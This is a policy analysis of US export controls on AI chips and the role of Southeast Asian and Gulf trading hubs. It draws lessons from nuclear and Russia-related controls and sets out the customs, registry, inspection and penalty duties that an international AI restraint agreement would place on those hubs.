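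BIS must process the licence applications, but it did not write the rule. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This raises doubts about how far the drafters considered the work involved, though it does not make the rule a bad one.

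US regulations give officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant. If a Singapore-owned cloud company ordered 100 servers with eight H100s each, for about $20 million, and could rent out every chip at $2 an hour, each 90-day delay would cost it up to $3.5 million in rental income. It could lose less by applying before its building was ready, but unlike its American competitors, it would still have to plan around a decision it could not predict.

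The cost of checking customers is harder to estimate. Chinese technology groups often own companies through several layers in places such as the British Virgin Islands or Hong Kong, and the structures change with each merger, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. Data-centre operators and local regulators often lack reliable ownership records. The November rule, which came after the article, makes the problem larger because suppliers must now check who owns a data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

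The new rule also burdens chip designers in the five countries. A factory that makes an advanced chip must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is enough evidence to the contrary. The new rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to provide that evidence. A Singapore company could therefore face extra checks even for a chip designed for cars or phones.

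### The five governments' choices

None of the Southeast Asian governments openly rejected the rule in its first days. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the details with US authorities and talking to affected companies. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" and did not want to become a hub for sending these goods to China. Kirida promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres. Ang reports that Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect operations and investment.

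Data-centre companies were cautious too. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, said on 17 November that "it's still an interim rule". BIS can change an interim final rule after reading the comments, but companies must comply with it in the meantime.

Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, an analysis published in Singapore in August 2026, describes the governments as seeking data-centre investment while trying to prevent Chinese companies from using the same data centres to reach restricted chips. The November rule makes these aims harder to reconcile, above all for Malaysia. If industry estimates are right that half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves customers in China, many operators must now obtain licences, find other customers or reduce what they offer to Chinese ones.

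The rule could also help these governments. Licence applications and the monthly reports on American companies would supply much of the list of chip importers that Malaysia has requested from the United States, at least for new shipments. If BIS shared them, customs officers in Johor could check each arriving server against the approved buyer and site, and Singapore's police, who waited months for Super Micro's records, could start the next investigation with some of the facts.

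### Does the rule reward enforcement?

In January 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi wanted strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they cracked down on transshipment. Singapore has since prosecuted server fraud cases. Three days after the latest charges, BIS released a rule that put Singapore in the same category as Malaysia, which had announced no findings from its own inquiry. The rule also covered Indonesia, which had raided a company at the FBI's request.

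The rule could discourage hubs from investigating chip diversion. Investigations produce arrests and court documents, which foreign officials can cite as evidence of risk, while a government that does not investigate has no such record. If both governments face the same licence requirement, the one that investigated has spent money on police work and drawn bad publicity without gaining easier access to chips. Country-wide licensing may also tempt local officials to leave the screening of buyers to the US government.

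Part of this criticism has good answers. Prosecuting people after the servers have gone is different from preventing diversion, and Singapore's prosecutions began with a tip, not with its own checks. The United States also had reason to want information about sales in a country that does not enforce American controls, even if its police are honest. And a hub that does nothing can still end up worse off than one that prosecutes, because BIS has threatened to give countries that tolerate evasion a lower status in its export control system.

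That threat gives a hub a reason to avoid the worst treatment. It gives much less reason to do more than the minimum, because the rule's summary describes how the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list but not how a country can earn removal. BIS has relaxed licensing for the Emirates, but partly in return for investment and military cooperation, so Singapore cannot infer from that case how far BIS would relax licensing in return for better customs checks.

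BIS could change these incentives without abandoning licences. It could promise faster decisions for buyers in a country that records the serial numbers of imported servers, answers requests for evidence and admits inspectors at short notice. It could then exempt that country's established data-centre companies if inspections found the servers in place. Diversion that local police uncover themselves should count in the country's favour, or at least not against it, because officials would otherwise have a reason not to report it.

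## How trading hubs enforced nuclear and Russia-related controls

The United States pressed trading hubs to control sensitive goods long before those goods included AI chips. In 2003, the seizure of a cargo bound for Libya exposed a nuclear smuggling network that had parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai. Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia adopted laws on strategic goods in the years around that discovery. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, hubs had to deal with the trade in ordinary electronics that Russia needed for missiles and drones.

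### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enrichment uses centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Khan's network ordered the parts from many companies, some of which did not know what they were making.

The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes one such order. BSA Tahir, a businessman based in Dubai, allegedly ordered 14 types of component from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and sent the finished parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. SCOPE's staff thought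 the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

On 4 October 2003 officials in the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and removed five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai to Libya. The parts were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. American and British intelligence officers told the Malaysian police about the network five weeks later.

Local law gave officials along the route little power to stop these goods. Malaysia's nuclear licensing law did not cover the components, and the police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. The Emirates had no strategic trade law before 2007. Singapore's export control act took effect on 1 January 2003, but the Malaysian police described the aluminium as uncontrolled. A customs officer who opened the crates might not have recognised the contents anyway. The police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear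 experts, who could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

Dawn reported that Malaysia later detained Tahir under its Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial. This removed one man from the trade, but no court tested the evidence. Dawn also reported that SCOPE belonged to a son of the prime minister, which is a reason to treat the police's clearance of the company with some caution. Still, the law did have a gap, which Malaysia did not close until 2010.

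### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every state. The United States had called for such a measure in September 2003, before the search at Taranto, according to *Appendix 11A*, published by the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* obliges states to have "appropriate laws and regulations to control export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export" of materials related to weapons of mass destruction. They must also establish end-user controls, punish violations, and regulate the financing and transport of this trade. Since 2004, therefore, hubs have been unable to dismiss controls on nuclear goods as another country's law, which is how Singapore and Malaysia describe American chip controls.

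The resolution did not define "appropriate" and set no deadline for states to pass laws. It only encouraged them to draw up lists of controlled goods. A committee collected reports from governments but had no inspectors and could not penalise anyone. Seven years later, the committee found that compliance was still improving and that much work remained (UN Security Council, 2011).

### The laws in Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia

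Singapore had its law 16 months before the resolution, but the first version was narrow. In *2nd Reading by MOS Iswaran on Strategic Goods (Control) (Amendment) Bill*, Iswaran (2007), a junior trade minister, told Parliament that the control list covered about a third of the items controlled by the four main groups of supplier states. The government had feared that a stricter system would delay traders, raise their costs and drive away legitimate business. Iswaran proposed adopting the full lists and requiring permits for transit and transshipment as well as exports.

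Even then, the government exempted most newly listed cargo that left a free trade zone within 21 days by air or 45 days by sea. Much of a transshipment port's business is in cargo that moves on quickly, and smugglers would also prefer to move their goods quickly.

The Emirates acted under more direct pressure. Milhollin and Motz complained in *Nukes 'R' Us* (2004) that Washington had not hinted at any penalty for Dubai's part in the Khan affair, while an American company was about to deliver 80 fighter aircraft to the Emirates. The threat of a penalty came in February 2007, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* proposed a new category for "Destinations of Diversion Concern", whose members could expect more licence requirements, more end-use checks and longer delays. The criteria included a large transit trade, inadequate controls and a government unwilling or unable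 to help stop suspect shipments.

Shulman (2007), writing for the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks nuclear trade, wanted the Emirates to be among the first countries in the category. On the same day, 12 March, the Emirati economy minister said her country was approving a law drafted with the US Commerce Department and that she was "very confident" of staying off the list, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). A Commerce official soon told colleagues that the Emirates would not be on it, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Export Law Blog. The president of the Emirates issued the law on 31 August (WAM, *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control*, 2007), three years and four months after Resolution 1540.

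The United States provided help as well as threats. At a workshop in Abu Dhabi that September, Emirati officials said they had modelled the section on strategic goods on Singapore's law because they saw their country as a similar trading hub, according to U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi's *Successful US* (2007). They had also copied Singapore's control list, which Singapore was about to replace with one that had over 1,000 more items. They worried that a country that trades but does not manufacture would lack the experts to judge licence applications. They asked for advance notice of American-licensed goods entering or passing through the Emirates. Malaysia's trade minister made much the same request about AI chips 19 years later.

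The Emirates had an export control law before it had a working system to enforce it. It set up the committee to run that system in 2009, according to Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020). Dunne's *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2012) notes that by March 2012 the country still had not formally published its own control list, which it needed before it could fully enforce the law. Dunne argues that most of the progress after 2008 came from the country's plan to build nuclear power stations, because foreign suppliers had to trust that their equipment would stay there. In January 2009 the Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and gave up enriching uranium itself, according to Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2009). G42 later accepted conditions on AI chips for a similar reason,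 to gain the trust of foreign suppliers.

Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the resolution and shortly before its prime minister met President Obama at a summit on nuclear security. MITI, the trade ministry, presented the law as a way to stop people from using Malaysia as a base for illegal arms deals. Fifteen years later the ministry used the same act for its AI chip permit.

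### How well the laws worked

The 2007 threat is often counted as a success. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States never had to finalise the category because the hubs it was aimed at created control systems. The hubs did pass laws, but Malaysia's came three years after the proposal. The Emirates escaped the list before its law was in force, so Washington gave up the threat before it could see whether anyone would enforce the law.

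Diversion through Dubai continued after 2007. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* includes an alleged scheme that obtained over 105,000 parts between October 2007 and June 2011 and shipped them to Iran through a company in Dubai. In another case, at least seven shipments of vacuum pump equipment that can be used in enrichment went to Iran through an Emirati free trade zone. The chronology relies heavily on American court and agency records, so it may miss cases that Emirati officials handled quietly. It also reports that these officials stopped more suspicious cargo after 2007. Trade with Iran was also worth a lot to the country, and Dunne puts Iran's share of Emirati re-exports in 2010 at 17 per cent.

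The Peddling Peril Index ranks 200 countries and territories by their strategic trade controls, scoring each on 104 indicators for a maximum of 1,300 points. Enforcement counts for twice as much as legislation.

| Hub | Overall rank | Legislation (out of 200) | Enforcement (out of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 192 | 348 |
| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 200 | 312 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 198 | 305 |
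| Kazakhstan | 43 | 196 | 317 |
| Turkey | 60 | 188 | 188 |
| Hong Kong | 94–95, tied with China | 197 | 58 |

Singapore scores higher than Germany on enforcement, and the Emirates gets full marks for a law it did not have when Khan's parts passed through. But the index relies on public information and expert judgement, so it cannot include shipments that nobody noticed. BIS has named 18 countries, including Singapore, the Emirates, Kazakhstan and Turkey, as common transshipment points for restricted goods bound for Russia or Belarus. Albright and colleagues found that these countries as a group scored above the world average. A hub with a good score therefore has the means to enforce controls but may not use them against a new kind of trade.

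### Electronics for Russia

Russian missiles and drones contain many foreign chips, mostly cheap types also used in cars and household appliances. Few were on traditional control lists. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom therefore drew up a common list of high-priority goods, based partly on components Ukrainians had recovered from Russian weapons. By 2024 it had 50 entries. The top tier consists of four categories of integrated circuit, including processors and memory chips.

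Each entry is a six-digit code from the system that customs services around the world use to classify goods. A bank in Istanbul or a customs officer in Kazakhstan can look for the code on an invoice without knowing how the chip works. Researchers can also compare what different countries report under the same code. But a single code may cover both a controller worth a few cents and an advanced processor worth thousands of dollars.

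Trade soon shifted to new routes. The Free Russia Foundation, an opposition group, calculated that the Emirates' microchip exports to Russia rose from $1.6 million in 2021 to $24.3 million in 2022. Bloomberg reported that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 to $3.7 million over the same period. These amounts are small compared with what went through China and Hong Kong. Turkey's exports of high-priority goods to Russia and five of its neighbours reached $158 million in the first nine months of 2023, three times as much as a year earlier, according to the Financial Times.

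By late 2023, controls had only slightly reduced Russia's imports of goods important on the battlefield. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that these imports totalled $8.8 billion in the first ten months of the year, about 10 per cent less than before the sanctions.

Pressure on banks had a quicker effect. On 22 December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China began to delay or refuse payments from Russia. Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024. China's monthly exports of high-priority goods to Russia dropped from more than $600 million in December 2023 to about $300 million the following spring, according to Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment. A US official said shipments from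 Hong Kong were 28 per cent lower in the first five months of 2024 than a year earlier.

Some of this fall may reflect false descriptions or payments through smaller banks, since traders had more reason to hide what they were selling. Even where the controls failed to stop the goods, they made Russia's war effort more expensive. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere.

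Several hubs also acted without adopting Western sanctions into their own law. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia in March 2023, and in 2024 it changed its customs system to block exports of several dozen types of American-made goods. Kazakhstan introduced online tracking of cargo. Both governments wanted to keep trading with Russia, but they had more to lose if their banks and companies came under American sanctions.

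AI servers have taken a similar route. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 of Dell's most powerful AI servers to Russia within a few months, for about $300 million. The reporters found the sales in trade records that named the server model, which can't be identified from a six-digit customs code alone.

### Singapore's controls on Russia

Singapore rarely imposes its own measures against a country without a UN Security Council decision, but it announced measures against Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine. On 5 March 2022 it banned exports to Russia of all military goods on its control list and all dual-use goods listed under electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. The ban covers transit and transshipment. Singapore also restricted dealings with four Russian banks.

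Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told Parliament that Singapore imposed the ban mainly because Russia had violated another country's sovereignty, a principle small states depend on for their survival, and had used its veto to block action by the Security Council. Singapore presented the ban as a defence of its own interests, not as a favour to the United States. On that reasoning, it could act again if another state invaded a neighbour, but it would not have to follow every American control.

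Singapore's legal steps against Russia were simple. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (Feroz, 2025) lists two legal bases for the country's controls: the Strategic Goods (Control) Act and trade prohibitions in its import and export regulations. The regulations already contained bans on trade with countries under UN sanctions, and the government added Russia to those bans. It could use the same regulations to stop AI servers from going to China, but China is Singapore's largest trading partner, while Russia accounted for about 1 per cent or less of its trade.

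Singapore's ban was also narrower than the Western controls. It applied to goods already on the strategic list, so it did not cover many of the ordinary chips that Russia wanted. Albright and colleagues name 38 governments that had committed to export controls substantially similar to the American ones. Singapore is not among them, and Taiwan is the only one that also appears on the BIS list of transshipment points.

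### How AI chips compare

| | Nuclear goods | Electronics for Russia | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared legal mandate | Binding on all states since 2004 | A coalition of about 39 governments; Russia can veto UN action | Mainly US law, with help from some allies |
| Suppliers | Many makers of metals, machine tools and parts | Dozens of chipmakers and countless distributors | One dominant designer, one main manufacturer and a few large server makers |
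| Recognising the goods | Hard even for experts, when parts arrive separately | Hard, because the chips are ordinary, though customs codes help | Easy from the model and serial number, but not from a customs code |
| Legitimate trade | Small for specialised parts, large for metals and machines | Very large and spread over many buyers | Worth tens of billions of dollars, much of it from a few big buyers |

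AI chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear parts or the goods Russia buys. Khan's network could replace one engineering company with another, and Russia could buy from any of thousands of distributors, but Nvidia and TSMC are much harder to replace. A customs officer could also compare a server's serial number with the maker's records, whereas the Malaysian experts had nothing to check SCOPE's parts against. The main weakness of chip controls is the lack of a shared mandate. Resolution 1540 gave the Emirates a reason other than American wishes to pass a law, and the law still took more than three years.

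Almost every government, including China's, accepted that Libya should not have a bomb, so a hub that stopped centrifuge parts offended few of its partners. A hub that stops AI chips risks offending China, which is both the target of the controls and a major customer of the hubs. A single missed shipment also matters less for chips. Five containers of AI servers would add little to what China already has, whereas five containers of centrifuge parts were a large step towards a weapon. Chip controls can therefore be useful even if many shipments get through, as long as they limit the total number of chips that reach China.

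The Russian case is politically closer to that of AI chips, since hubs had to decide whether to support controls that the Security Council had not approved. But threatening banks worked partly because most could survive without Russian business. Few banks in Singapore or Hong Kong could give up Chinese business, and a US threat to cut off those that kept it would do far more damage to the American economy than the threat over Russia did. Russia's army could also make do with modest numbers of old chips, whereas a Chinese AI developer needs thousands of recent ones in the same place. Its purchases are therefore easier to notice, but it can also rent the chips in Johor. Libya's nuclear program and Russia's missile production both needed physical goods, so the hubs' experience with those goods offers no guide to policing remote access.

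## What an agreement to restrain AI would have to require of trading hubs

A buyer who wanted to escape a restraint agreement would look for the hub with the weakest checks. The agreement would have to set duties for every large hub, so its members would have to give the hubs the evidence, money and chips that make those duties worth accepting.

### Why smugglers use the weakest hub

If three hubs detect 40, 10 and 5 per cent of diverted shipments, a smuggler who can use any of them will choose the third. If the first hub hires more customs officers and starts to detect 60 per cent, the smuggler still uses the third, and just as many chips get through. If the third hub raises its rate to 40 per cent instead, the smuggler moves to the second, and the share of shipments lost rises only from 5 to 10 per cent.

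The detection rate needed to deter smuggling depends on how profitable it is. Suppose a smuggler buys a batch of servers for $10 million and resells it in China for $15 million, and officials seize every shipment they detect. If p is the chance of seizure, the expected profit in millions of dollars is 15 × (1 − p) − 10, so the smuggler breaks even if officials seize one shipment in three.

| Share of shipments seized | Expected profit per batch |
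|---|---|
| 5% | $4.25m |
| 10% | $3.5m |
| 33.3% | zero |
| 40% | loss of $1m |
| 60% | loss of $4m |

Smuggling through the hub with the 40 per cent detection rate was already unprofitable before that hub improved. To stop the trade, the other two hubs would both have to raise their detection rates above one third.

The calculation assumes that the smuggler loses the whole batch in a seizure, has no costs beyond buying the chips, pays no fine and cares only about the average result. Freight and false paperwork costing $1 million a batch would lower the break-even point to 27 per cent. A fine of $10 million would lower it to 20 per cent, if the smuggler pays it. The threat of prison lowers it further for people within reach of the police, but an organiser who stays abroad and uses a front company may risk only the goods.

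The resale price can change too. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, an essay on lessons from trade policy, argues that the incentive to get around a barrier grows with the price gap it creates. If seizures made chips scarcer in China and the batch sold for $20 million, the break-even point would rise to 50 per cent. Better enforcement makes each successful shipment more valuable, although fewer customers can afford to pay double.

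### When the weakest hub matters less

Smugglers have a limited choice of routes, because a large order for a country with hardly any data centres looks suspicious. They need a hub with enough legitimate trade to hide their orders. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip tracking, describes two US cases, from August 2025 and October 2026, in which prosecutors allege that people in California sent chips or servers to China through both Singapore and Malaysia. The second case involves more than $300 million of servers. If smugglers keep using the same two hubs, better checks there could matter a good deal.

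Moving to a new hub also costs money. If new front companies, bank accounts and a believable data-centre project cost $5 million, a smuggler with a single batch would lose money even in the hub that detects only 5 per cent, while one with ten batches would expect to make $37.5 million. Switching costs therefore deter small operators more than the large networks that move most of the computing power.

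Wang reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of competition between states that enforce export controls and states that evade them. In the model, tighter controls raise costs for the enforcing states, which gives the evaders an advantage. But once enforcement makes evasion expensive enough, the intermediaries go back to complying.

Controls at the source weaken the argument most, because they apply whichever hub the smuggler picks. Suppose the server maker's checks catch 30 per cent of false orders in time to confiscate the goods. A batch sent through the weakest hub then has a 66.5 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.95) of escaping both checks, so the smuggler loses slightly more than one batch in three and smuggling is no longer profitable. But if the maker only refuses the order, the smuggler keeps the money and can try again under another name.

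Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each type of equipment on the main nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 makers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Chipmakers lose track of their chips after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a few big distributors sell to a large, scattered network of resellers. They think tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. An agreement would have to create that cooperation, and most of it would take place in trading hubs.

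### Duties at the border

Hubs would first need to write a common control list into their own law, because customs officers can stop only what that law controls. Each member would list the same chips and servers, defined by computing power, and make it an offence to export them without a permit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose shared lists that national agencies would enforce, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The main difficulty is political, since parliaments would have to accept a frequently changing list that other governments help to write.

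Chip designers can respond to any control list by making a chip that falls just below its threshold. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international chip register, cites the H800 and H20 as chips Nvidia developed to work around US controls. A rule that also counted the combined computing power of a shipment would catch large orders of such chips.

Export permits alone would not cover goods in transit or sales by brokers, who arrange deals between two other countries and may never handle the goods. A transit permit would let officials check the next recipient while the servers are still in port. A brokering permit would matter more in Singapore, where most of the goods Nvidia billed to local addresses never entered the country. If every such sale needed its own permit, Singapore would have to process billions of dollars' worth of routine orders. It could instead give large, well-known companies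 a general permit and require them to report their sales afterwards, while new trading companies would apply for a permit for each deal.

A broker could avoid the rule by moving its invoicing to a state without one. A shipper could declare AI servers as ordinary computers, but officials could detect this by comparing the declaration with the maker's sales record.

The same permits would have to apply in free-trade zones, where traders can store and re-export goods without paying import duty and with fewer customs formalities. Zone operators would record serial numbers when servers arrive and leave. These requirements would slow a business that depends on speed. Smugglers could still put other machines in the labelled crates, so officers would have to open some of them.

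### Tracking owners, chips and users

Companies that buy large numbers of AI chips should have to tell the hub's government who their ultimate owners are and who will use the chips. A false answer would then be a local offence. Officials or exporters could check the answers with software that searches company filings for links to restricted buyers. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as moderately effective and note that they screen buyers before a sale rather than monitor them afterward. A smuggler could use a stand-in owner, or buy an honest company after it has received its servers. The duty to report should therefore last as long as the company has the chips.

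A registry of chips by serial number would connect these declarations to particular machines. The maker would enter each chip when it leaves the factory, and every later sale or move would need a new entry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a registry, in which each sale requires updating the owner and location. To prevent false entries, the registry could hold the seller responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms that it has arrived.

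The registry's database would be small. The world has about 20 million advanced AI chips, enough to fill roughly 2.5 million eight-chip servers. According to *OHGOOD*, most makers already give their chips serial numbers. It would cost more to keep the entries accurate and to protect commercial secrets, since the registry would reveal how much computing power each company has.

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, predicted that a globally enforced chip registry would reduce smuggling immediately. That was too optimistic, because an owner can report that a server is still in Johor when it has gone to Shenzhen, or declare chips broken and sell them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, addresses the second problem by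 counting broken chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction.

Inspectors would have to check the registry against the machines. Each hub could consent in advance, by law, to short-notice visits to data centres and warehouses, with its own officers present. Operators would worry about their customers' secrets. A dishonest operator could also show inspectors fake machines. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, so inspectors should switch machines on as well as read the labels. Location checks over the network could reduce the number of visits.

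Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a company that had shipped its chips to China could not do. They rate this as highly effective, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Owners would want replacement chips and payment for the interruption.

None of this reveals who is using a chip over a network. Data centres would have to report which customers rent large amounts of computing power and who owns those customers, and let auditors compare the reports with the capacity supplied. This would seriously intrude on customers' privacy, which is a reason to collect identities and quantities but not the content of the work.

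As with the US threshold for remote access, customers could stay below the reporting limit by dividing their rentals. If a company rents 500 H100s from each of four operators, each operator sees only a quarter of the total. To detect this, a central office would have to add up reports from different operators and countries, and operators would have to report rentals well below the limit the agreement sets for a single user.

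### Penalties that organisers cannot escape

Higher penalties lower the detection rate at which smugglers break even. Singapore's strategic goods law allows a fine of up to three times the value of the goods, or $30 million for the $10 million batch. A smuggler who had to pay that fine would break even when officials caught only one shipment in nine. A government can raise a fine much faster than it can quadruple the share of shipments its officers detect.

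A front company with no assets will not pay, however. Hubs could require new buyers to leave a deposit, which they would lose if they could not produce the servers at an inspection. A deposit of $5 million on the $10 million batch would lower the break-even point to 25 per cent. At 5 per cent interest, the deposit would cost an honest buyer $250,000 a year, so an established company with a good record should be able to earn an exemption. Directors and hidden owners should also be personally liable, and any company they control should be banned from buying more chips.

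### What hubs would need in return

Supplier states would have to give the hubs evidence. Singapore's government says its police waited 16 months for useful records on Megaspeed. An agreement could require supplier states to provide sales records and serial numbers within, say, 14 days, and allow more time for witness interviews. A state that needed to protect its own investigation would have to give written reasons for the delay and a new date.

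An agreement could also require chipmakers and server makers, as a condition of exporting, to register serial numbers before shipment and answer requests from a hub's police directly. The companies will resist this because it would expose their sales files to foreign investigators, but it would also protect honest suppliers from buyers who give them and customs different accounts.

The members should also share the cost of each hub's inspections. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the $23.7 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025 would have raised about $24 million. Under the weakest-link argument, much of the money should probably go to inspections in the hubs that detect least, even if richer hubs contribute more.

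Hubs that carry out these duties would also want an assured supply of chips. That would require sales to them to go ahead unless officials find a specific problem within a fixed time. There would also need to be a published procedure for a hub to regain this treatment after losing it.

Finally, companies should get a hearing before a supplier state blacklists them. The US Entity List grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. An immediate hearing could prompt a smuggler to move the servers. To prevent this, officials could freeze new shipments and inspect the existing machines on the same day, then hold the hearing within a month.

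### What published proposals say about hubs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for restraining AI or verifying that states restrain it. The proposals agree much more about registering chips than about policing the chip trade.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspections of suspected sites on request | 7 |
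| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Checks on customers who rent computing power | 2 |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | 2 |
| Limits on non-members' use of members' data centres | 1 |

According to the comparison, every proposal includes a location register except the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, though that proposal does call for a global registry of the chip supply. The comparison has no category for the evidence or money that supplier states would owe hubs. It also covers only technical feasibility, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may defeat a measure before technical ones do.

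The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the most detail. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, including serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the transfer. Sales to other members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial.

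The limit of 16 H100s is very low for a hub. It equals about 253,000 TPP, or about 2% of the US threshold for remote access. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it, so a freight forwarder's warehouse could count as a site that needs monitoring. Under the draft, the sending and receiving states would coordinate a shipment's route and custody, but a state that the goods merely pass through would have no such role. It would only have to let inspectors into its "transport hubs" and show them the records. To work in Singapore, a treaty would need to specify who is responsible for servers held there between flights.

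Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would begin with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits. Only states whose AI regulation had passed international checks could import the most advanced chips. This would reward hubs for joining, but the reward would depend on how they regulate AI developers. A hub with few developers could meet that test easily and still have weak customs checks.

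*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical facility in Singapore that obtains chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them. Its proposed remedies include more visits by enforcement officers, tamper-evident cameras and a ban on future shipments to the offender. These are sensible, but they depend on a licensing system like that of the United States and on its officers being able to enter the building.

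### A rule that also binds the United States and China

A hub that wants to help enforce the present US controls has to check whether a buyer is Chinese. If an agreement bound the United States and China equally, the hub would instead check whether the chips were registered and going to a monitored site. A Chinese company could then be a lawful customer in Johor, and an American data centre there would lose the special treatment it has under the US rule. Hubs would also have to control Chinese-made chips, which US export rules mostly do not cover.

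An agreement would improve the hubs' legal position. Singapore and Malaysia say they have no duty to enforce another state's unilateral controls, but they would have agreed to this rule themselves and would be obliged to enforce it, much as UN Resolution 1540 obliges every state to control nuclear goods. Prosecutors in both countries could charge a smuggler with breaking the rule itself, without having to show that the smuggler lied to a supplier.

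China would also have a reason to help with investigations, because its own inspectors would want to know whether missing servers had reached the United States. US controls now depend on how well officials can audit chips inside China, where American leverage is limited, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). If China had accepted the limits, its customs service could confirm whether a missing server had arrived there.

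The incentive to smuggle might shrink as well. A Chinese company that only wanted to run permitted AI services could buy registered chips at the normal price. If that reduced the resale value of the smuggled batch from $15 million to $11 million, a hub could make the trade unprofitable by seizing 10 per cent of shipments. Buyers who wanted to break the agreement would still pay much more, so hubs would face fewer but more determined smugglers.

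An agreement could bind the United States and China equally and still give hubs less say than either. The draft by Scher and colleagues puts an executive council in control, with those two countries as its only initial members. Either country could block an inspection that a hub had requested, and the two could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. Scher and colleagues defend a small council as faster and expect it to grow. A hub would have good reason to demand a seat on the council, or at least a vote on changes to its own duties.

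### Objections from the hubs

Hubs can reasonably object that these requirements let foreign governments decide what they may trade. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how countries once mostly coordinated their export controls but now use them alone and even negotiate them in trade deals. The US rule of January 2026 shows why this can look unfair. It eased licensing for direct exports of H200-class chips to China but, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), left a presumption of denial for re-exports of the same chips. A trader in Singapore would therefore probably be refused a sale that an American exporter might be allowed to make.

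A treaty would answer much of this objection if each member's parliament approved it, the hub's own officers took part in inspections, and two large states could not later rewrite the duties by themselves. Malaysia already has a similar dispute over whether its trade agreement with the United States covers only existing US controls or future ones too. Members could accept technical updates automatically but keep the right to vote on new kinds of duty.

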